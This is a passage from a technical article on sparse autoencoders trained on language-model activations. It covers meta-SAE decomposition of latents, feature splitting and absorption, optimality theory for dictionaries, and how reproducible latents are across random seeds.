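This is still far more than chance. If every meta-latent were active on the same number of latents, the first graph would link about 0.7% of pairs, and two unrelated graphs of that size would share about 0.7% of their links. If some meta-latents were active on more latents than others, that share would be higher, but not above about 8%, because even the most common meta-latent is active on only 2% of latents.

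Part of the disagreement may come from how the graphs assign parts. The cosine graph treats each narrow latent separately. The meta-SAE selects a few meta-latents that work well together, so it can leave out a relevant one if the others already cover it. The replacement experiment changed the directions but kept this selection method, and the results were nearly the same. Bart and colleagues suggest sparse linear regression on a narrow SAE's decoder directions as another way to decompose the wide latents. Building the second graph that way would show how much of the disagreement comes from the directions.

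A commenter on the post pointed out that an ordinary SAE trains more often on common concepts, because they occur in more text, while a meta-SAE trains equally often on every decoder direction, whether its latent fires on one token in a hundred or one in a million. A meta-SAE should therefore represent common concepts more coarsely, and rare ones more finely, than an ordinary SAE of the same size. One of the researchers found this plausible and added that meta-SAE training more strongly favors features that split a lot, because they help to reconstruct many latents. The features a meta-SAE learns therefore depend on how the wide SAE divided its dictionary as well as on what GPT-2 represents.

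### Splitting "talk"

Meta-latents can also show what changes when a latent splits. To study this, Bart and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the 195,840 decoder directions of all eight SAEs in the width series.

The 24,576-latent SAE has a latent for the word "talk" with one active meta-latent, which stands for talking or speaking. Bart and colleagues write that it splits into seven latents in the 49,152-latent SAE, but they list only six. All six keep the talking meta-latent, and five add others:

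| Latent in the 49,152-wide SAE | Meta-latents added to talking/speaking |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; "conversation", "discussion" or "interview" |
| "talk" as the first word of a sentence | Imperative verbs |
| "talk" in the future, as in "let's talk about" | "let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | None |
| "talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | Verbs used as adjectives; profane or explicit language |
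| "talking" or "chatting" | "conversation", "discussion" or "interview" |

Most of the additions are not specific to talking, because many other words can be imperatives or verbs used as nouns. If the wide SAE has split other verbs in the same way, it uses a separate latent for each combination of verb and grammatical role, as in the coloured-shapes example. Again, not every part makes sense, since "talking point" has no obvious connection to profanity.

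The parent's single meta-latent is weaker evidence of simplicity than it looks. Directions close to a narrow SAE's latents tend to recur in several of the eight SAEs, so the meta-SAE's training data contains many near-copies of them. Training therefore favors a dedicated meta-latent for each such direction, whether or not it is simple. Bart and colleagues suspect that this largely explains the "talk" result. They also found that latents from smaller SAEs have fewer active meta-latents on average, as this explanation predicts.

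Training the meta-SAE only on directions from the 49,152-latent SAE would remove this bias. If the "talk" children still shared one meta-latent and differed in the others, that would strengthen the case that splitting adds parts.

### Moving Tokyo to France

If meta-latents correspond to something GPT-2 uses, changing one should alter the model's behaviour predictably. Bart and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without affecting the others. They used Paris, Tokyo and Cairo, whose names and relevant attributes are all single tokens.

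The 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for Tokyo and Paris. In the simplest intervention, the researchers set the Tokyo latent to zero and the Paris latent to the value it has on text about Paris. This changed all four attributes they tested.

For a finer edit, the researchers removed some of Tokyo's meta-latents, added some from Paris, and steered GPT-2 with the resulting direction. Tokyo has four meta-latents, for cities, names starting with T, Japan, and endings of the form "-i*o". Paris shares the city meta-latent and has four others, for "-us" substrings, French cities and regions, features of Romance-language words, and capital cities.

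In one edit, they removed the meta-latents for cities, names starting with T, and Japan, and added the one for Romance-language words. These are the log-probabilities that GPT-2 gave to the Japanese and French answers, with the higher one in bold:

| Attribute of Tokyo | Unmodified model | Tokyo latent replaced with Paris latent | Meta-latent edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | **Japan −11.1**, France −16.9 | Japan −19.3, **France −10.0** | **Japan −12.3**, France −13.3 |
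| Language | **Japanese −9.6**, French −16.4 | Japanese −14.1, **French −9.9** | Japanese −12.2, **French −10.9** |
| Continent | **Asia −12.4**, Europe −14.8 | Asia −14.6, **Europe −13.3** | **Asia −13.1**, Europe −14.4 |
| Currency | **Yen −11.2**, Euro −15.0 | Yen −13.2, **Euro −12.4** | Yen −13.3, **Euro −11.5** |

After the edit, GPT-2 assigns more probability to French and the euro than to Japanese and the yen, but still places Tokyo in Japan and Asia. Replacing one whole latent with the other changes all of these attributes at once.

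The edit is less selective than the preferred answers alone suggest. Japan's lead over France falls from 5.8 to 1.0, so the country nearly changes too. The edit is still partly selective. Compared with the full replacement, it has about a third of the effect on country and continent, three quarters of the effect on language, and a slightly larger effect on currency.

All these probabilities are tiny. Even "Japan", with a log probability of −11.1, is less likely than under a uniform guess (−10.8). The table therefore shows how the candidate answers rank, but not what GPT-2 would write. Bart and colleagues used probabilities because GPT-2 small is poor at generating these facts. They did not check whether the edits damage the model's performance on other text.

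They found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents. If any of Tokyo's four could go and any of the four found only in Paris could be added, that makes 256 combinations. They managed to change:

- the currency alone
- the currency and language
- the currency, language and country
- all four attributes

Each successful edit includes all the changes from the previous one, so no edit on the list changes Tokyo's country without also changing its language and currency. The meta-latents give more control than the whole latents, but not independent control of each attribute.

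The choice of meta-latents seems to matter. The edits changed the currency most easily, whereas scaling down the full replacement's effects in proportion would change the country first and the currency last.

The labels are an unreliable guide to that choice. The first edit removed the meta-latent for Japan, but GPT-2 still predicted Japan, presumably because the prompt still contains the word "Tokyo" and the information survives elsewhere in the activation. Other effects do fit the labels. The meta-latent for Romance-language words changes the language to French, and the one for French cities changes all four attributes.

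The "-us" meta-latent has a stranger effect. With the same three Tokyo meta-latents removed, adding it makes GPT-2 place Tokyo in France and give it the French language and the euro, but not move it to Europe. Bart and colleagues considered whether "-us" might single out Paris among major capitals, but found this unsatisfactory, partly because the edit had removed the meta-latent for cities. The word "Paris" also doesn't contain "-us". More likely, the label is incomplete. It summarises the latents on which the meta-latent is active, but the direction may also carry information about France.

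### Does a decomposition show that a latent isn't atomic?

A commenter on the post doubted that finding a decomposition proves much, because even an ideal SAE might allow a smaller, lossy meta-SAE if the data contained rare events or properties that the meta-SAE could ignore with little added error. One of the researchers replied that the features of an idealised SAE should have no structure relating them, so there would be nothing for a meta-SAE to find. He wasn't sure such an SAE was possible, or even desirable.

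The reply sets a demanding standard for atomicity. If GPT-2 had basic features for "dog" and "wolf", overlapping directions would be useful because similar words tend to follow both. A meta-SAE could then find a shared "canine" part, even if the model never represented "canine" separately. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalised decomposable latents during training and found that too strong a penalty made reconstruction much worse. He attributes this to the penalty forcing apart directions whose similarity reflects real structure in the data.

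The 55.47% figure would be easier to interpret with a better control. Random directions are a weak baseline because an SAE's decoder directions don't spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, and any unevenness makes them easier to compress. A fairer control would be a meta-SAE trained on artificial directions with the same overall spread but no shared components. The gap between the two scores would measure the structure that shared components are needed to explain.

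*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar test with meta-SAEs a quarter of the size of the SAEs they decompose, again with four active meta-latents on average. At the largest dictionary size, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and 42% for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn their latents in nested groups. For BatchTopK, the shared structure also increased with dictionary size. Decomposability therefore depends partly on how researchers train the SAE, not only on the language model. But 42% is still well above zero, so the Matryoshka latents also fail the standard of no shared structure.

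If an optimally scaled reconstruction captures 55% of a direction's squared length, its cosine similarity to that direction is about 0.74. The stitching experiments in GPT-2 used a threshold of 0.7 to separate novel latents from reconstruction latents, so by that standard an average latent and the sum of its parts are only just similar enough to count as a match.

Bart and colleagues acknowledge the gap, writing that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents". They suggest that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may break down further. If it is unique, the natural list of basic features includes a separate entry for Einstein alongside the shared parts. The existing latent would still not be atomic, because it would combine that entry with the shared parts.

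This also explains how the Einstein latent can count as both novel and composite, since the two tests measure different parts of its direction. Adding the latent to a narrow SAE could supply the part unique to Einstein, while the meta-SAE finds the parts the narrow SAE already has.

An even harder problem is that a direction can be decomposable even if the model doesn't compute it from parts. Suppose the Einstein direction contains a German component. GPT-2 might detect the name and then activate a separate German feature, which the SAE combines with Einstein in one latent because the two always occur together and its training favours fewer active latents. Or GPT-2 might have learned a single response to the name, whose direction happens to be close to those of German things. The activations would be the same in both cases, so the two can't be distinguished using the SAE or the meta-SAE.

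Telling them apart requires evidence about the rest of the network. One could check whether later layers respond to the German component of "Einstein" the same way they do in "Berlin", or whether earlier layers write that component separately from the rest. The Tokyo experiment provides some evidence of this kind because it changes the model's output, but its mismatched labels and small number of cities make it weak evidence that GPT-2 uses the meta-latents as separate variables.

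*Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, a short follow-up post from September 2024, used automatically generated prompts to test possible components of individual latents. It reports that latents are often less decomposable than their descriptions imply, though it covered few latents and some prompts may have failed to capture what a latent responds to. This doesn't necessarily contradict the meta-SAE results. A latent's encoder could respond only to Einstein's name while its decoder direction, which is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, combines components for science and Germany.

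Bart and colleagues relate the problem to a philosophical debate about how concepts are built from other concepts. In the containment model, a complex concept has the other concepts as parts. In the inferential model, it is only related to them in a special way, usually because thinking of one disposes us to infer the others. If "Einstein" relates to "German" inferentially, latents would form a network of mutual relations, and there might be no atomic latents from which the rest are built. Bart and colleagues show some sympathy for the containment model when they call some latents more atomic than others, but they take no position on which model fits GPT-2.

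The researchers are similarly cautious about the meta-latents. They think meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than the wide SAE's latents, but they don't claim to have found the true atoms, and they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width. In the comments, one of them described the contribution as showing that latents can be decomposed, not that meta-SAEs are the best way to do it.

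The evidence counts against treating the latents of the 49,152-latent SAE as atomic. Many of them share interpretable components, and a few hundred words such as "talk" could fill thousands of entries with variations on the same grammatical roles. But the meta-SAE can't supply a list of atomic latents either, because someone has to choose its size too. Bart and colleagues note that a meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would learn the same latents again. With 2,304 meta-latents, the Einstein latent has a component for electricity but none for relativity, and a different number of meta-latents might have produced different components.

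## Why does training favour split and combined latents?

An SAE's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and low total activation. It has no term for atomicity, and a dictionary that combines two simple features in one latent often has a lower loss than one that keeps them separate. The reason is mostly geometric, as the coloured shapes example shows.

### The cost of a blue square

Suppose each of the three colours and three shapes has its own direction of length 1, with all six at right angles to one another. A blue square then produces the activation "blue" + "square". The two possible dictionaries compare as follows.

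| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Latents active on a blue square (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of their activations (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √2, or about 1.41. Decoder directions have length 1, so the "blue square" latent must activate at 1.41 to reproduce that sum. The L1 penalty is therefore 29% lower than with separate "blue" and "square" latents, which would each activate at 1. Leask and colleagues use the same example to explain why larger SAEs learn combinations. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but its training similarly favours combinations, because using one latent for the blue square frees another for the same token.

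This calculation doesn't depend on how often blue things are square. Every object has one colour and one shape, so combined latents reduce its sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41 even if colour and shape are statistically independent.

How much an SAE gains from combined latents depends on its width. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each has its own, but 100 if each colour-shape pair does, so a narrow SAE has no room for all the combinations.

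Whether training favours a combined latent also depends on how much the features vary in strength. If an object is blue with strength 1.2 and square with strength 0.8, a "blue square" latent that mixes the two equally leaves a squared error of 0.08. With λ = 0.01, its lower sparsity penalty reduces the loss by only about 0.006. But an SAE with room for both kinds of latent could use "blue square" for the strength the two features share and "blue" for the remaining 0.4. The activations would then sum to 1.53, compared with 2 for separate "blue" and "square" latents, with no error.

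### A test with four features

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real training produces such combinations. The paper used a tiny network with a two-dimensional hidden layer and four input features, arranged in two pairs. Every input contained one feature from each pair. The network stored each pair along its own axis, with the pair's two features in opposite directions, so the combinations lay along the diagonals.

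SAEs trained on this hidden layer mostly learned the diagonals. When the two features in an input always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. Changing the learning rate or the sparsity penalty did not reliably fix this. Neither did an extra penalty on similar decoder directions, because the four diagonals are as far apart as the four axes.

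Commenters questioned whether this was a failure. In the equal-strength version, every data point lies on a diagonal, so the combinations are arguably the real features of the data. The SAE also gets no information about which axes the researchers intended. Anders accepted the criticism of the equal-strength dataset.

In a further version, 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. The SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably. The L1 penalty can't explain the remaining combinations. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, latents along the axes need a total activation of 0.63 on average, and latents along the diagonals need 0.77. SAEs that still learned the diagonals had therefore settled on a worse solution than was available. When every input is a pair with independent strengths, the diagonals need slightly less total activation, 0.94 compared with 1.00.

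Combined latents give a lower training loss when features nearly always come in pairs, but training can produce them even when they don't lower the loss. The experiment is a special case because two pairs of features have exactly four combinations, so the SAE needs no extra latents to represent the combinations. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the original features when there are many of them and each combination is rare.

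### Feature absorption

Combining features in one latent reduces the sparsity penalty even more when one feature always accompanies another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S, so the "short" feature never appears without the "starts with S" feature. If an SAE gives each feature its own latent, both latents fire on "short" and their activations sum to 2.

Alternatively, the decoder direction of the "short" latent can also include "starts with S", so the general latent can stay off. The reconstruction is the same, but only one latent is active and the total activation is 1.41. Unlike the combined shapes, this takes no extra latents. The general latent now means "starts with S, except for 'short'".

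Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect "feature absorption". They first produced it with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

They then allowed one of the rarer features to occur only alongside the common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent gained the common feature's direction. The other two latents did not change. At these frequencies, absorption slightly lowers the pair's average total activation, from 0.30 to 0.27, and nothing in the loss penalises it.

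### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects the letter from the model's activations, and compared it with the SAE latent that best matched it. No SAE did as well as the probes.

One SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word. A latent that responded to variants of "short" fired instead.

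The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, the "short" latent was about five times as active on that token as the main latent usually is on S words, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main latent usually does.

The researchers then removed the "short" latent's contribution, and the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. When they first took the S direction out of that latent, removing the latent's contribution no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using first-letter information that the SAE had stored in the "short" latent.

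A person reading the main latent's top examples would see only words starting with S and miss the exception. A latent that seems to track biased or deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps, which matters for safety work.

In sparser SAEs, which have a low L0, these letter latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many cases. They missed fewer at a high L0 but fired on more wrong ones. The best balance was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though it varied by letter.

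Absorption would explain the missed cases at low L0, because stronger sparsity pressure increases the benefit of turning off the general latent. A wider dictionary should also increase absorption, because it has more specific latents that can take over parts of a general one. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and concluded that adjusting width or sparsity alone was unlikely to remove it.

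### Splitting without gaps

The result of ordinary feature splitting is easier to describe than the result of absorption. For example, another Gemma SAE had two latents for words starting with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Together they covered the whole concept, and each had a simple description. With absorption, part of the concept is in latents whose main meaning is something else.

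Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by training a probe on the single best latent for a letter and then adding more latents. A large jump in the F1 score means the concept is spread over several latents. The score jumped in this way for the letter L when they added a second latent. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same method and counts a rise of more than 0.03 as a split.

The cutoff affects how much splitting a researcher finds. A concept spread over dozens of specific latents might never produce a jump large enough to meet it, because each additional latent would cover only a few more words.

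### When splitting has no natural end

Splitting can also go well past any distinction a person would find useful. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom passed the bill to" with the recipient's name. An SAE should need at most two latents to represent a binary property of the sentence, such as whether the recipient is named first or second. But SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's activations have split binary features of this task into many smaller latents that are harder to interpret. This is known as over-splitting.

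*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that if activations vary only along a single line, an optimal SAE never needs more than two latents, one for each direction from a central point. A binary property alone therefore doesn't explain why an SAE would use many latents. The more likely explanation is that sentences with the same name order also differ in other ways, and the SAE lowers its penalty by learning separate latents for common combinations of these differences.

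A property that varies continuously gives training a reason to keep adding latents. Suppose its values lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers the circle with evenly spaced decoder directions. Three are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, using the two nearest directions each time. But more directions lower the average total activation:

| Latents on the circle | Average sum of activations |
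|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.01 |

The sum approaches 1 but never reaches it, so adding another latent always brings some gain. Each latent covers a short stretch of the circle, like a tile. The circle is a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface, so this form of splitting is called manifold tiling.

Tiling can use up latents that a dictionary needs for other features. With λ = 0.1, a ninth latent on the circle lowers the loss by about 0.0012 each time the circle's property appears. A first latent for a missing feature of strength 1 lowers it by about 0.9 each time that feature appears. The ninth latent therefore lowers the average loss more if the circle's property appears more than about 750 times as often as the missing feature. Word frequencies in ordinary text differ by much more than that, so a wide SAE could have many latents for one common manifold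 and still lack latents for rare features.

Common measures of SAE quality may not reveal any of this. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that an SAE can score well while splitting one feature of the network into several latents.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Narrow SAEs have a different problem, feature hedging, in which a latent takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured this effect.

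In the absorption example, the general feature appears alone in 20% of inputs and together with the specific one in 5%. Suppose the SAE can use only one latent for both. Ignoring the penalty and the decoder bias, the average squared error is 0.05 if the latent's direction matches the general feature exactly, but 0.038 if it tilts about 13 degrees towards the specific feature. The tilt adds a small error when the general feature appears alone, but removes a much larger one when both features appear.

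Hedging puts some of the specific feature into the general latent because of the reconstruction term in the loss, while absorption puts the general feature into the specific latent because of the pressure for sparsity. A weaker sparsity penalty should therefore reduce absorption but not hedging. A wider dictionary can reduce hedging by giving the specific feature its own latent, but that latent can then absorb the general feature.

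If hedging in GPT-2 small is also strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, it would affect the three narrowest SAEs in the width series most, and their latents would be poor candidates for the simple parts that latents in wider SAEs combine.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

The calculations above each compare two particular dictionaries. Dorrell instead derives conditions that any dictionary must meet if no small change can improve it.

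A child feature such as "labrador" never appears without its parent feature, "dog". If each has its own latent, tilting the child's decoder direction slightly towards the parent's allows the parent latent to be a little less active whenever the child is active. This lowers the total activation without adding reconstruction error. Repeating this step keeps lowering the loss until the parent latent is completely off on labradors, so training can reach absorption gradually.

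If the child sometimes appears without the parent, the same tilt adds some of the parent's direction to reconstructions that shouldn't contain it. This added error grows with the square of the tilt. When the penalty is small and the child often appears alone, the tilt stays slight and the two latents remain mostly separate.

For two latents, one of Dorrell's conditions is

1 − cos θ ≤ (child's highest activation while the parent is off) / (child's average activation)

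Here θ is the angle between their decoder directions. If the child never fires while the parent is off, the right-hand side is zero. The condition then holds only if cos θ is 1, meaning the two latents have the same direction. So an optimal dictionary can't contain a general latent and a separate, more specific one that fires only when the general one does, even if the language model represents that hierarchy.

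Latents that never fire together satisfy the conditions much more easily, which explains why latents for individual breeds would replace a general "dog" latent. On Dorrell's account, absorption is a version of the same process. It also turns a hierarchy into a set of alternatives, but one of them is "any dog that has no latent of its own".

The theory also predicts that splitting continues as dictionaries widen. In the extreme case, one optimal solution has a latent for every data point, except that data points in the same direction from the decoder bias can share one.

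By Dorrell's test, an additional latent can lower the loss as long as the error on some training activation has a length greater than λ. He estimates λ at about 2.3 for the GPT-2 SAEs, in the units of his formula. The widest SAE in the series has an MSE of 1.14. If that is an average over the 768 coordinates, a typical error has a length of about 30, far above λ, so the series ends well short of the width at which splitting would have to stop.

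These results describe an ideal SAE that always finds the best activations for its dictionary. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal.

### Do trained SAEs follow the theory?

Dorrell checked his conditions on the layer 8 SAE with 24,576 latents from Bloom's earlier GPT-2 release. He tested every pair among the 3,700 latents that were active on more than 0.5% of about 65,000 OpenWebText tokens. None of the 14 million pairs violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, and none of those violated it either.

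The same SAE did produce violations on data unlike its training data. One latent, which responded to foreign words in English text, fired almost everywhere on French Wikipedia. As a result, a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fired only where the foreign-word latent also fired. Applying the SAE to activations from layer 4 instead of layer 8 produced 146 violating pairs. The test can therefore detect strict hierarchies, and it found none among the common latents on ordinary English text.

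This fits the theory, but the test is lenient. A pair can pass because of a single token on which the child fires strongly without the parent, even if the child is almost entirely nested inside the parent. The 0.2% cutoff also excludes nearly two thirds of the dictionary. Highly specific latents usually fire rarely, and a latent for one day of the week would probably fall below the cutoff. Dorrell may therefore not have tested the pairs most likely to form a hierarchy.

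He also tested a related condition on an SAE's reconstruction error. This condition predicts hedging, where a "dog" latent has to take on part of the labrador direction if the dictionary has no "labrador" latent. The SAEs with 768, 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and 24,576 latents all met the condition on OpenWebText. Their errors are therefore consistent with an optimal dictionary, but the test doesn't identify hedging in any particular latent.

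Results on artificial data are a reason for caution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on mixtures of 256 known features in a 64-dimensional space, varying the proportion of features that formed parent-child pairs. Theory for a simpler, two-feature case predicts a latent that merges parent and child. But across 200 main training runs and 3,300 faster ones, no SAE learned a merged latent by Plascencia's definition, and none recovered all the original features.

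The SAEs instead reconstructed the data almost perfectly with latents that mostly matched no particular feature. In the main runs, between 23% and 48% of the latents were active on an average input, about 10 to 28 times the true density of features. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without recovering the features, and trained SAEs don't necessarily reach the solutions that theory describes.

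The GPT-2 SAEs are probably not in the same state. At most 4.6% of their latents are active on an average token, and many of the latents have clear meanings. But Plascencia's results mean that an argument about the lowest possible loss can't establish what a particular SAE has learned.

For GPT-2 small, the evidence that training causes these effects is mostly indirect. The meta-SAE experiments found latents with shared components, but couldn't show that the sparsity penalty had combined those components. Chanin and colleagues tested absorption on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, not on GPT-2. The circle calculation is only an idealised example, but GPT-2's representations of calendar years lie along an arc, so they would be a natural place to look for tiling.

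Bloom trained every SAE in the width series with the same λ, so the series can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of width. Training several SAEs of one width with different penalties would be a more direct test. If the penalty causes latents to combine, a meta-SAE should find less shared structure in dictionaries trained with a weaker penalty.

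## Do two dictionaries of the same width learn the same latents?

A canonical list must also be unique. One test is to train SAEs of the same width on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets their starting weights.

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 small SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a match in the other SAE, using the same 0.7 threshold as in the stitching experiments. Only 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent SAE (879 of 1,536) had a match in the 768-latent SAE. Doubling the width seems to change the dictionary much more than retraining it does.

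Leask and colleagues do not say which widths the 94% covers, or whether the runs differed in their starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. We can't find out from the published width series, because it has only one SAE per width and all eight share a seed.

A shared seed can also make dictionaries look more alike. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think earlier work that successfully matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on that shared seed. If Bloom's code gave SAEs of different widths some of the same starting weights, the 57% may be too high.

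*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) gives some separate evidence of stability in GPT-2. Training with two different seeds gave similar results in layers 2, 6 and 10, even though the seed changed both the starting weights and the text samples.

### Much less agreement in other SAEs

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, a language model about the size of GPT-2 small. They used TopK for both SAEs and trained them on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

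The researchers matched the two dictionaries' latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

In the Pythia comparison, only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%, which Paulo and Belrose kept in the version they published at ICLR 2026. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, where both work, gave 53% for Pythia under a very similar definition, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

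As more seeds were added, the share of latents with a partner rose slowly. With nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no partner in any of the other eight. Latents that fired rarely were the least likely to be shared.

Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to fire on characters inside longer words. A dictionary can therefore lack an interpretable latent that another of the same width has, so its feature list can be incomplete as well as not unique.

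### Nearest matches and one-to-one matches

The 94% and 42% figures are not directly comparable, partly because Leask and colleagues let several latents share a match. Suppose SAE A has two latents whose directions are 40 degrees apart. SAE B has one latent halfway between them and another at right angles to all three.

Both of A's latents have a similarity of 0.94 to B's middle latent, so nearest matching counts 100% of A's latents as shared. One-to-one matching can use the middle latent only once, so it pairs A's other latent with one at a similarity of 0, and the shared fraction drops to 50%. Nearest matching from B's latents to A's would also give 50%.

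The 57% figure for the two narrowest GPT-2 SAEs also depends on nearest matching, because one-to-one matching could pair at most 768 of the 1,536 latents, or 50%.

For SAEs of equal width, though, the choice of matching rule has made little difference. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of matches when they used nearest neighbours instead. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also compared the two rules in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that 98% of the latents matched under either rule were matched under both. Most of the gap between 94% and 42% must therefore come from something else.

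### L1 and TopK

The type of SAE is a likely cause. The GPT-2 width series uses ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, while Paulo and Belrose's main results come from TopK SAEs. When they compared several types on GPT-2, the ones trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this in more detail. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on GPT-2's residual stream after layer 7. If they number layers from 0, as is usual, this is the same site as the width series. The SAEs were trained on the same activations in the same order, so only their starting weights differed.

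For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match above 0.7. The average was about 75%. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared several types of SAE at the same width:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
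|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

With a similar number of active latents, the L1 SAEs are much more stable than the TopK SAEs but reconstruct the activations less well. Poorer reconstruction does not fully explain their stability, because the L1 SAE with 91 active latents has more stable latents than the TopK SAE with 32, even though the two explain almost the same variance.

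A two-dimensional example suggests why an L1 penalty might help different seeds learn the same latents. Suppose two features point along perpendicular axes and their strengths are never negative. Latents along the axes reconstruct every input exactly. So do latents tilted 10 degrees outwards, at −10 and 100 degrees, if both can be active at once. A TopK SAE that can activate both latents reconstructs the inputs equally well with either pair, so the seed could decide which pair it learns. The tilted pair needs 23% more total activation, so an L1 penalty favors the axes. The example would also explain why the TopK SAEs became less stable as the number of active latents increased.

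The effect of width is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs agreed less across seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share for GPT-2 at layer 7 barely changed, from 44.7% to 43.2%, while the unstable share fell from 8.0% to 5.1%. In Pythia-160M at the same layer, the unstable share rose from 6.2% to 46.8%.

### Song and colleagues' consistency score

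Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between training runs and try to improve it. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with n latents each, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over one-to-one pairings

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder directions from the two dictionaries. A score of 1 means every latent has an exact counterpart, ignoring sign.

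The score is an average similarity, not a percentage of shared latents. A score of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8 and so passes the 0.7 threshold. It could also mean that 80% of pairs match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.

For SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK SAEs and 0.47 for standard SAEs, which use ReLU and an L1 penalty. For SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.79 for TopK and 0.57 for standard SAEs. They conclude that a suitable design can achieve high consistency.

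Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ordering, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. Dead latents may be part of the reason, since Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had more of them on Pythia. A dead latent may keep a nearly random direction, and by a rough calculation its best match would have a similarity of only about 0.15. If, hypothetically, half of an SAE's latents were dead and the rest matched at 0.8, its PW-MCC would fall to about 0.47. Song and colleagues don't report that half were dead.

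For each type of SAE, they selected the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC, so the scores compare the most consistent SAE of each type in their search rather than SAEs with equal sparsity or reconstruction error. On Pythia, the highest-scoring standard SAE used the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, so an even stronger one might have scored higher.

Common latents were more consistent, as in Paulo and Belrose's results. In the Pythia TopK SAEs, the average similarity between partners rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. A language model also rated the similarity of the paired latents' written descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58, and below 2 for the least similar pairs. Latents with similar directions therefore usually have similar interpretations.

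### What changes between seeds?

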